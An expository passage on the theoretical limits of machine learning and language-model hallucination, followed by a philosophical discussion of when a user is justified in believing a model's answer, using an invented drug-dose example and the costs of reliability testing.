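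The no-free-lunch theorem makes the problem precise. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, and a model has learned the right answers to six. There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible sets of answers to the other four. Whatever the model replies to one of these questions, it is right in eight of the 16 cases and wrong in the other eight. Averaged over all 16, every learning method gets two of the four questions right, which is no better than tossing a coin. A standard textbook version is this:

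Suppose a learning method has to learn a yes-or-no rule from m correct examples, and there are more than 2m possible inputs. For any such method, there is some rule and some distribution of inputs for which it has at least a 1 in 7 chance of ending up with an error rate of at least 1/8.

Learning can still work, because most conceivable rules have no pattern at all and the world seems more regular than that. A method can do well if it favours the kinds of rule the world follows, but the examples alone can't prove that it favours the right ones.

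### Probably approximately correct

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a form of guarantee that learning theorists now call PAC, for "probably approximately correct". In the simplest case, we assume that the true rule is on some finite list H, and the learner picks any rule on the list that fits all m examples. If

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule is wrong in at most a share ε of future cases. With a million rules on the list, and ε and δ both set to 1%, 1,843 examples are enough. A rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.99<sup>1,843</sup> chance, about 9 in a billion, of fitting them all. Even if nearly all of the million rules are that bad, the chance that any of them survives is below 1%.

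The guarantee assumes that the examples and the future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. If every patient in the data weighs less than 100 kilograms, both dose rules fit the data, and the guarantee does not cover a patient who weighs 120 kilograms, even though all the data is accurate.

### Facts without a pattern

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no rule that a model could learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

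Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, meaning a model that has had only its first stage of training on a large corpus, should be expected to hallucinate even if the corpus contains no errors. They do this by turning the model into a judge of whether a text is valid:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Let err be the probability that the model produces an error.
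2. Make a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors chosen at random from E.
3. Count the model as judging a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err<sub>judge</sub> be the share of items it misjudges.

The result is

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>judge</sub> − |V|/|E| − c,

where c measures how badly the model is calibrated. To find c, take all the texts with a probability above 1/|E| and compare how often they occur in the model's output and in the training data.

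To prove the bound, suppose the judge accepts a share q of the errors and rejects a share r of the valid items. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces one of them with probability at least q. Each rejected item has a probability of at most 1/|E|. If the model is well calibrated, texts with probabilities this low make up about a share r of its output. Valid texts in this low-probability group can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are only |V| valid texts. The rest of the group must be errors. Adding the two kinds of error gives the bound, since q + r is twice err<sub>judge</sub>.

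If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and misjudges half the items. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave a lower bound on hallucination under ideal conditions, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". They use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds a walker records belong to species she has recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays it mentions only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays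 it doesn't mention at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The exact bound is a little lower. If s is the share of statements that appear only once and N is the total number, then with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c.

With s = 20% and c = 0, this comes to 18.9% for a billion statements but only 7.7% for a million. The bound assumes that the questions follow the same distribution as the corpus and that birthdays are random. A model could memorize every date in the corpus, including those of people mentioned only once, and still make these errors about people missing from it, so correcting the existing statements wouldn't help.

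### What abstention can remove

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". The program avoids the bound because it is badly calibrated in their sense. A base model can't easily avoid the bound this way. If c were not close to zero, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, so training tends to push c towards zero. Later training has other aims and need not keep c near zero. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies to base models and doesn't support the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models.

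Abstention removes errors about missing facts if the model can tell that they are missing. It doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP", not as letters. A related model that spelled the word out before answering counted correctly, so the error came from the first model and not from a missing fact.

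Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because benchmarks reward it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% confident would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% confident would gain half a point.

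This shows that guessing maximizes the score under the usual scoring rules, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from those rules. Developers can already penalize wrong answers in training, whatever the public benchmarks do.

### A truth chosen to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a broader conclusion with a diagonal argument, the method used in Turing's proof about halting programs. Suppose we list models and questions, then define the "truth" so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on.

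| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If answers can be any text, we can also choose the true answer to each question n so that it differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question, and in the same way each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. If a program can produce the list, a program can also compute these true answers.

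Xu and colleagues prove that for every language model there is some truth on which it errs, and they construct that truth from the model's own answers. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, but the theorem doesn't show that a model errs about the truth we care about. If the questions are all sums, for example, a calculator program with enough memory answers every one correctly, even though someone could invent a "truth" that contradicts it. The theorem does rule out a training procedure that could learn every computable function from examples.

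The result has two other limits. A model that never answers a question outside its training data never hallucinates, and the main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from elsewhere, such as a database. The problem of induction arises again when a model answers a question that its examples leave open, because some possible truth fits all the examples and makes the answer wrong.

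*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that every model, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some queries. Its proof assumes that a program can list all computable models. No program can do this if every program that always gives an answer counts as a model. The truth built from such a list would be computable, so it would be on the list, yet it would differ from everything on the list. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering one model at a time or a set that a program can list, such as all models that run within certain time limits.

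### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. All the questions after the 20th would together come up about one time in a million, so hardly anyone would notice if the model got every one of them wrong.

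Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a single training method can in principle make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, whatever the true answers are and however the questions are distributed. Given enough correct examples from that distribution, the method achieves this with a probability as close to 1 as desired. It memorizes the examples and returns a blank for any other question. With enough examples, it will have seen nearly every question that people are likely to ask.

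For questions of up to 20 characters in an alphabet of 27, the proof requires more than 10<sup>30</sup> examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about the truth, and that nobody can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough without knowing something about how long the questions tend to be. They don't recommend the method, and use it only to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations users see, which must come from the data or the training method.

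The results are compatible because they make claims about different things.

| Result | Models or methods | Truth | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any one computable model | Some truth built to defeat that model | Errors on infinitely many questions |
| Suzuki and colleagues, negative result | All computable models | One truth that defeats them all | Errors on infinitely many questions |
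| Suzuki and colleagues, positive result | One particular training method | Every truth | Errors as rare as desired, with enough data |
| Kalai and colleagues | Any calibrated base model | Random facts | An error rate of at least about the share of facts seen once |

The last two rows are also consistent with each other. As a corpus grows while the questions keep the same distribution, the share of facts seen only once eventually shrinks towards zero, and so does Kalai and colleagues' bound. Real corpora are still far from that point for obscure facts. Questions about a rare drug also make up a tiny share of all questions, so errors about it barely affect the overall error rate, but they still matter to the few patients who take it.

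### Good networks that no algorithm can find

According to the University of Cambridge, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems, accurate and stable neural networks exist but no algorithm can produce one, however much data it has. A network is stable if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the right network depends on whether some quantity is exactly 0 or slightly above it. An algorithm can read the quantity to any number of decimal places, but if every digit is 0, it can never determine which network to build. More measurements of the same kind don't help, because even an accurate measurement isn't exact.

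The problems in the paper include reconstructing a signal from incomplete measurements, as some medical scanners do. For every K above 2, there are problems for which no algorithm has more than an even chance of computing a network accurate to K digits, although some algorithm can compute one accurate to K − 1 digits. A hospital might not need the extra digit. The researchers say that AI can be reliable in specific areas with specific methods, and they want a theory of which networks algorithms can compute.

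*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, training a network of preset size and layout produces an inaccurate or unstable network, even though accurate and stable ones exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the best internal numbers for a certain small type of network, but adds that this doesn't rule out approximating what the best network computes. Two networks with very different internal numbers can give almost the same answers. None of these theorems implies that a language model must get a dose limit wrong.

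### A learning problem that set theory leaves open

In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues found a case where the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle whether learning is possible. The learner sees random points between 0 and 1 from an unknown distribution concentrated on a list of points. It must name a finite set of points that will probably include most future draws.

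Whether this is possible depends on a kind of compression. If the points were whole numbers, we could take any two, keep only the larger, n, and recover a finite set that includes both, 0, 1, 2, …, n. We can do something similar for points between 0 and 1 if the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The points can then be put in an order in which each point's predecessors can be written as a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on. From any three points, we keep the last one in the order, x, and whichever of the other two comes later in x's list. We can then recover a finite set that includes all three, made up of x and everything in its list up to and including the other point we kept.

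Standard set theory, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis. It also allows so many sizes of infinity below that of the real numbers that no such compression exists, however many points we keep. Ben-David and colleagues show that the problem is not learnable in that case.

The result is very far from practice. A computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, so its possible points can be listed like the whole numbers, and the simple compression works. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) objects that no algorithm solves the original problem in any case. The "learner" is only a mathematical function, and it relies on an order that nobody can compute. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, therefore calls the problem "independent" of the axioms and keeps "undecidable" for questions no program can answer.

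*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) finds the same phenomenon in a setting that looks much simpler, where the learner can't make random choices and has to pick a rule from a given class. The class is simple in that its rules can't label any three points in all eight possible ways. Learning theorists normally treat such classes as easy.

### No checker for a probability

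Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, contrast proof with learning from data. Lean's kernel can check a model's proof, but when a model estimates a 30% chance of rain, they write, "There is no verifier here". Whether or not it rains tomorrow, the outcome would be compatible with a true probability of 30%, 50% or 90%.

They conclude that the machine must supply the missing proof itself. On their definition, a machine learns a true probability only if it meets two conditions:

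- Its estimates converge to the true probability.
- It proves that they will, using only mathematics and the recorded data.

The second condition requires certainty. Kim and Kang argue that a machine that assigns its own convergence a probability below 1 has to allow for error infinitely often, so even if it is always right, it is right only by luck. They also reject PAC guarantees as a way to learn a true probability. These guarantees assume that all cases come from the same distribution, which no finite record can prove. Kim and Kang call this circular because the assumption is already a claim about the probability the machine is trying to learn.

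An inference from data can depend on an unproved assumption without being circular. Suppose we draw a ball from an urn 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and get red 7,000 times. If the urn stays the same and the draws are independent, there was at least a 99.9% chance that the observed share would be within 2 percentage points of the true one. We haven't proved that the urn stays the same, but we learned that about 70% of the balls are red from the draws, not from that assumption. The data can also count against the assumption, for example if most of the red draws came in the first half. The assumption might still be false, which is a real weakness in the guarantee.

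Proofs also depend on unproved premises. Kim and Kang let the machine assume the axioms of arithmetic without proof, but they don't let it assume anything general about the world. Without such an assumption, finite data about the past doesn't imply anything about the future, so their standard excludes nearly everything people usually call learning from experience. A machine that is 99.9% sure its estimates will converge may also forecast just as well as one that is certain, because allowing for the possibility of an error doesn't mean the machine has made one.

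Kim and Kang's own example of successful learning avoids induction. They imagine a corpus of every sentence people have used up to some date and define a sentence's true probability by that corpus, so a machine with the whole corpus can calculate the probability by counting. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover sentences nobody has used before, which language models handle all the time. They suggest that the example offers a clue to why these models succeed, but most of the success that needs explaining is with new sentences.

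Kim and Kang are right that no mechanical check can replace the assumption about future cases, and they accept that PAC guarantees are very useful in practice. Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen patients take 40 milligrams of the invented drug and none comes to harm. We can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the drug harms at most 0.1% of such patients at that dose. Nobody has yet learned the risk to the next patient by Kim and Kang's standard, but a doctor could still reasonably rely on the trial after checking that the patient is similar to the participants.

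## When a machine's answer counts as knowledge

A doctor who has read the trial of the invented drug can explain why she believes that 40 milligrams is safe. A second doctor asks a language model, gets the same answer and believes it. Whether the model knows the safe dose is a separate question from whether the second doctor now knows it. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no knowledge, and a student can fail to learn an answer from a professor who knows it because he thinks she is joking. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model mostly needs an answer to the question about the second doctor.

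### Whether the machine knows

On the traditional analysis, a machine has to believe something in order to know it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) looks for something like belief in language models by treating their confidence as a degree of belief. On the Bayesian account of belief, this degree is a probability, and irrelevant information should leave it unchanged. If a coin toss has nothing to do with the drug, then

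Pr(the limit is 0.5, given that the coin landed heads) = Pr(the limit is 0.5).

The models were confident and accurate when the researchers supplied true evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, and conflicting evidence led to inconsistent replies. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well the evidence supports its answer. This doesn't prove that models have no beliefs, because people break the rules of probability too.

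*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Roughly, a system tacitly knows something if a single internal state explains all the outputs that depend on it. Suppose a model gives the capital of France as Paris and also names Paris when someone asks where French ministers work. If one state causes both answers, overwriting it changes both, whereas a model that had memorized the two sentences separately would need two changes. This kind of knowledge could help developers explain and correct a model, but it doesn't have to be true. A single state could also store the misprinted limit of 5 milligrams per kilogram, which would make the model wrong about every patient.

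*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects to judging a model's worth as a source by its inner states. Documents, checks and people who answer for decisions can all improve how people use a model without giving it beliefs. For example, two hospitals might use the same model, but only one displays the manufacturer's page beside each answer and has a pharmacist compare the two. Doctors at that hospital have better grounds for what they believe, even though the model is the same.

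### What could justify the doctor

On one traditional view, a belief is justified only if the person has reasons she can inspect, such as the trial report and the calculation 0.5 × 80 = 40. Applied to machines, this view leads to a demand for transparency. Durán (2025) rejects this demand in *Beyond transparency*, describing it as the view that a user is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the user has reason to accept that account. For example, if a program diagnoses flu, a tool called LIME can list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. But even an accurate account of how a model reached a dose may trace it back to a misprint.

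Alvin Goldman proposed a different test in 1979. Under his view, reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the person can't defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that the process has to produce true beliefs much more than half the time, though not always. Eyesight and memory usually qualify, but guesswork and wishful thinking don't. A belief reached by inference is justified only if the beliefs it starts from are justified too. If a doctor correctly multiplies 5 by 80 but took the 5 from an unreliable page, her belief that the dose is 400 milligrams is unjustified.

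Laurence BonJour objected with the story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. When this power leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York, his belief seems unjustified even though the process behind it is reliable. A doctor who obeys an unlabeled box that happens to give perfect doses is in much the same position. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by comparing them with a mental list of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles the unreliable ones. This explains why people judge Norman harshly, but it doesn't show whether they are right. It also settles little about a new language model, because people with different lists would classify it differently.

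People also learn much of what they know from testimony, or what others tell them. David Hume thought a listener needs evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, while Thomas Reid thought we may believe people unless we have a reason not to. The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a view like Reid's and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, later extended his work on testimony to computer-aided proof.

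Sanford Goldberg argues that a listener's justification for a belief depends partly on the speaker's. If a witness's belief falls just short of being justified, the listener's belief does too, however carefully he listens. If this applies to models, a doctor's care in reading an answer can't make up for an unreliable model.

A model may not give testimony at all, since nobody can hold it responsible for a false statement as they could a person. Perhaps it only passes on the manufacturer's testimony. But unlike a photocopier, a model can blend several sources into one answer, so the doctor would need some reason to think that it had reproduced the limit unchanged.

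### Which process, over which questions?

Reliabilism needs a way to decide which process produced a belief, and the difficulty of doing this is called the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman imagine that Smith sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon. The process that led him to believe it is a maple can be described as using his senses, using his eyesight, or recognising maples in good light. Each description covers a different set of cases, with a different share of true beliefs, and none is obviously the right one.

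Language models have a severe form of the same problem. The figures below are invented, and the last row assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same words.

| Description of what the doctor did | Share of true answers |
|---|---|
| Asked a language model a question | 85% |
| Asked this model a medical question | 92% |
| Asked this model for the limit of a rare drug | 40% |
| Asked this model for this drug's limit in exactly these words | 0% or 100% |

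If 90% is enough, the doctor is justified on the second description but not on the first or third. On the last, she is justified whenever the answer is true, so a lucky guess would also pass the test.

Erik Olsson suggests describing the method as ordinary people would. In an experiment by Martin Jönsson, people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and tended to choose the same verbs for how the characters did it. But the natural description of the doctor's method is "she asked the chatbot", which is far too broad to be useful. James Beebe would instead keep dividing the cases until no further division makes a statistical difference. Testers can partly do this, for example by separating rare drugs from common ones. Critics reply that the procedure may not yield a single answer, or may divide the cases so finely that calling an answer reliable again means only that it is true.

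Goldman thinks that an evaluator may not need the exact description. For example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and can fairly conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. He can do this because her shots are much alike. Questions to a language model vary far more, and its accuracy can vary with them. The Olmo 3 model scored 96 on competition mathematics but 31 on obscure facts.

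The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so anyone who claims a system is dependable has to specify in what respects and under what conditions. A useful claim about a model might be that it gives the correct adult dose limit for at least 99% of the drugs on a certain list when doctors ask in English. A doctor still has to decide whether the claim covers her question and check that it applies to the current model, since a developer can replace a model without changing the product's name.

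### The argument over the four-colour theorem

Philosophers argued about knowledge from computers long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Such a map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list, but every arrangement on the list is impossible in a smallest map. Alfred Kempe had tried this in 1879 with only four cases, and Gonthier notes in *Formal Proof* that ten years passed before the mistake in Kempe's proof was found. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand cases, which only a computer could work through.

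In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what kind of knowledge mathematics is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof convinces people, can be written formally, and is short enough for a person to survey.
2. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof in a lifetime.
3. Our confidence in that part depends on evidence that the computer worked properly, as confidence in an experiment depends on the instruments.
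4. We therefore know the theorem partly from experience, and not by reasoning alone (a priori), as people had thought they knew all mathematics.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A proof too long for a reader to follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, whoever produced it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computation relies on experience, but thought the same was true of calculation by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know such a theorem only partly by reasoning. He added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

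Secco and Pereira also point out that Tymoczko used "survey" in two senses: checking every step, and seeing why the steps together are enough to prove the theorem. Nobody could check every step by hand, but Appel and Haken could see why the steps were enough. Appel answered doubts about the calculation by arguing that the result was easy to replicate, since any reader could write a program to repeat the calculation.

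Burge compared relying on a computer with relying on memory. A mathematician working on a proof may use a lemma she remembers proving last week. She doesn't test her memory first, and her argument contains no premise about its reliability. The theorem follows from the lemma, and she may trust her memory unless something casts doubt on it. In Burge's view, she may rely in a similar way on a computer that carries out steps she understands and could in principle do herself. She can then know the theorem by reasoning alone, though she would lose that justification if she learned that the computer was faulty.

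This argument applies to a proof checker but not directly to a language model, because nobody can describe what the model does as steps a mathematician would take. If a model writes a million-line proof and a checker checks it by rules the user understands, Burge's argument suggests that she can know the theorem without knowing how the model found it. The Lean faults of 2026 complicate this, because they give anyone with a proof from an untrusted source a specific reason for doubt. To remove that doubt, the user has to find out which version of the kernel she ran and what its developers have fixed, which she can't learn by reasoning alone.

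### Computation that nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if no human could know all those parts. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) identify two obstacles. The computer may discard the steps before anyone sees them, or keep a record too long to check. Someone reading one step a second would need nearly 32 years to read a billion steps, which a modern processor can carry out in about a second.

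If justification required following every step, scientists could hardly ever believe a computer simulation. Durán and Formanek therefore adapt Goldman's view. On their account, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
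- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represents individual people and another that represents whole populations. If both predict the same course, the prediction is less likely to be a side effect of how one of them was built.

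Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require researchers to have reasons for trusting these methods. If a simulation uses random numbers, for example, someone has to check the random number generator, and then the method of checking it. They acknowledge that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. The requirement helps with cases like Norman's, but it brings back much of the demand for reasons that reliabilism was meant to avoid.

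In his later work, Durán extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people without convictions. They measured an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, although an AUC measures how well a method ranks cases, not how many it classifies correctly. His main argument, which doesn't depend on this figure, is that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of the shape of their face.

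That verdict is plausible, but a reliabilist has to explain how a process with such a good record can be unreliable. Durán answers that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs, and a record of past successes may not reveal that tendency. He also doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more diverse set of faces. For instance, it might have learned to recognise where the photographs came from.

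Under his definition, a reliable algorithm must produce true outputs most of the time, and people must have built and maintained it by approved methods. But a team could follow all the approved methods and still produce a model that is usually wrong about rare drugs. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) separates three things supporters want from the theory: a way around opacity, a justification for believing results, and reassurance that people can trust computational methods. Careful procedures might well reassure people without justifying any particular belief.

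All four sources provide weaker evidence for a language model than for a typical simulation. Nobody has written a specification of correct medical advice to verify a model against. Benchmarks contain wrong answers and leaked questions, different models often make the same mistakes, and a model's track record is less useful for predicting how the next version will perform.

### When a system vouches for itself

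A good record might still persuade us that a model is reliable, unless we relied on the model to compile that record. Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, though she has no evidence that it works. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After many such observations, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. A gauge stuck on "full" would have the same perfect record, because she never checks the tank any other way.

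Now suppose that a model decides which documents in its training corpus are accurate, and that the developer cites its record as evidence that it does this well. The objection goes as follows:

1. A record supports a claim of accuracy only if someone has compared the model's verdicts with the truth.
2. If the model, or another model with the same errors, supplies the "truth", the two will match even where the verdict is wrong.
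3. A result that would be the same whether or not a claim is true is no evidence for that claim.
4. So a record of this kind doesn't support the claim that the model is accurate.

Suppose the model grades 1,000 documents and gets 40 wrong. If it reviews its verdicts using the same beliefs that led to them, it approves all 1,000 and appears to be 100% accurate instead of 96%. The review would also have shown 100% if it had got 400 wrong. Having a new model trained on the approved documents do the review doesn't solve the problem, because the new model has learned from the first one's choices.

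The second premise is strictly true only if the reviewer shares all the errors. A self-check can also count against a model. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, anyone could tell without looking up the date that at least two were wrong. Approval is much weaker evidence. If a reviewer approves 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.1, which raises a probability of 50% to about 52%. Löb's theorem sets a related limit on what formal systems can prove, whereas this objection is about evidence.

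People face a similar circularity. William Alston argued that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on the senses. We check a glance by looking again, and a memory against a diary we remember writing. Stewart Cohen pointed out that bootstrapping is a problem not just for reliabilism but for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before we have evidence that the source is reliable. James Van Cleve added that rejecting all such theories seems to leave us knowing very little. So if circularity alone ruled out knowledge from machines, it would rule out most human knowledge too.

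This reply defends the possibility of knowledge, but it doesn't improve Roxanne's record. Some philosophers think her mistake was to run an investigation that could never have counted against the gauge. Each human sense does face checks it can fail. A stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and a person who misjudges a step falls over. A proof checker, a laboratory or a patient's blood test can provide such checks for a model. We may have no choice but to start by trusting our senses, but we don't have to give a model the same initial trust, because we can test it from outside.

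### Four right answers

In each of the following cases, a user believes a model's answer and the answer is true.

| Case | Can the user give good reasons? | Did a reliable process produce the belief? | Did someone who knew pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that a checker accepted, with a faithful statement | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| An answer recalled from a leaked test | Only reasons that don't apply | Yes, if the answer key is reliable | Probably |
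| An answer from the one true page among several false ones | No | Not if the choice of page was luck | Yes, but by luck |
| An answer to a kind of question nobody has tested | No | Perhaps, but nobody can tell | Unclear |

In the checked-proof case, the user has read the Lean statement and definitions and run the proof through current versions of separate kernels. The model might fail in 95 of 100 attempts, but she believes only the statements whose proofs pass. The relevant process therefore includes the checker, and that process is very reliable even though the model is not. Someone who insists on inspecting every step will still object if the proof is too long to read. Apart from that objection, all the accounts agree that she knows the theorem, though on Tymoczko's view she knows it partly from experience.

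Suppose the question about the baker's rolls leaked into the training data, and the model returns 26 from memory. Most people would say that a student who looks up 26 in a dependable answer key knows the answer, so memorization alone doesn't rule out knowledge. But the user trusts the model because it scored 72% on a benchmark, which she takes to mean it can work out problems like this one. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief and still not know, often because the justification depends on something false. Her belief may be such a case. The leak undermines her estimate of how well the model will do on new questions more than her belief that the answer is 26.

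Next, suppose that five pages mention the invented drug. Four give the misprinted limit, one gives the true limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, and the model happens to repeat the true one. This raises the generality problem again, because the model's method is always right if we describe it as repeating that page, but right only a fifth of the time if we describe it as repeating one of the five at random. The second description fits better, because the user could easily have got the false figure, and many philosophers hold that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. If the model had instead chosen the page because it carried the manufacturer's signature, and manufacturers' pages are usually right, the same answer could give the user knowledge.

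Finally, suppose testers have tried the model only on doses for adults, and a doctor asks about a newborn. If the model is in fact reliable about newborns, Goldman's original view implies that her belief in its answer is justified, and she may know the answer. On the view that requires inspectable reasons, she doesn't know it. Durán and Formanek would want evidence that the model is reliable for such questions. Whichever view is right, she can't tell whether the model is reliable or usually wrong about newborns, so she shouldn't assure the parents that the dose is safe.

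### What a claim of reliability costs

Someone has to test the model on newborns to move the newborn question out of the last row of the table. If a hospital wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 is wrong, the 3/n rule requires about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. If one answer is wrong, the hospital needs about 47,400 trials in all.

An expert who takes ten minutes to judge each answer would need two and a half working years to judge 30,000 answers. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials and 250 working years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance, before people start to use it, for software that needs extremely low failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,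 the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Even 30,000 successes give less comfort than they may seem to. If the hospital starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that the next 30,000 answers will also all be right is

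30,001 / 60,001 ≈ 50%.

This is consistent with the 95% figure, because a system that fails once in 20,000 answers meets the hospital's target but will probably fail at least once in the next 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones doctors will ask, and that one result doesn't affect the chances of another. Thirty thousand versions of the same question about the same drug would meet neither condition. The generality problem also increases the amount of testing needed. If newborns, pregnant women and patients with kidney disease each need a separate guarantee, each group needs its own 30,000 trials, and a new version of the model may require all of them again. A developer could have another language model grade the answers in an afternoon, but if the grader shares the tested model's errors, a perfect score might be only weak evidence that the answers are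 correct.
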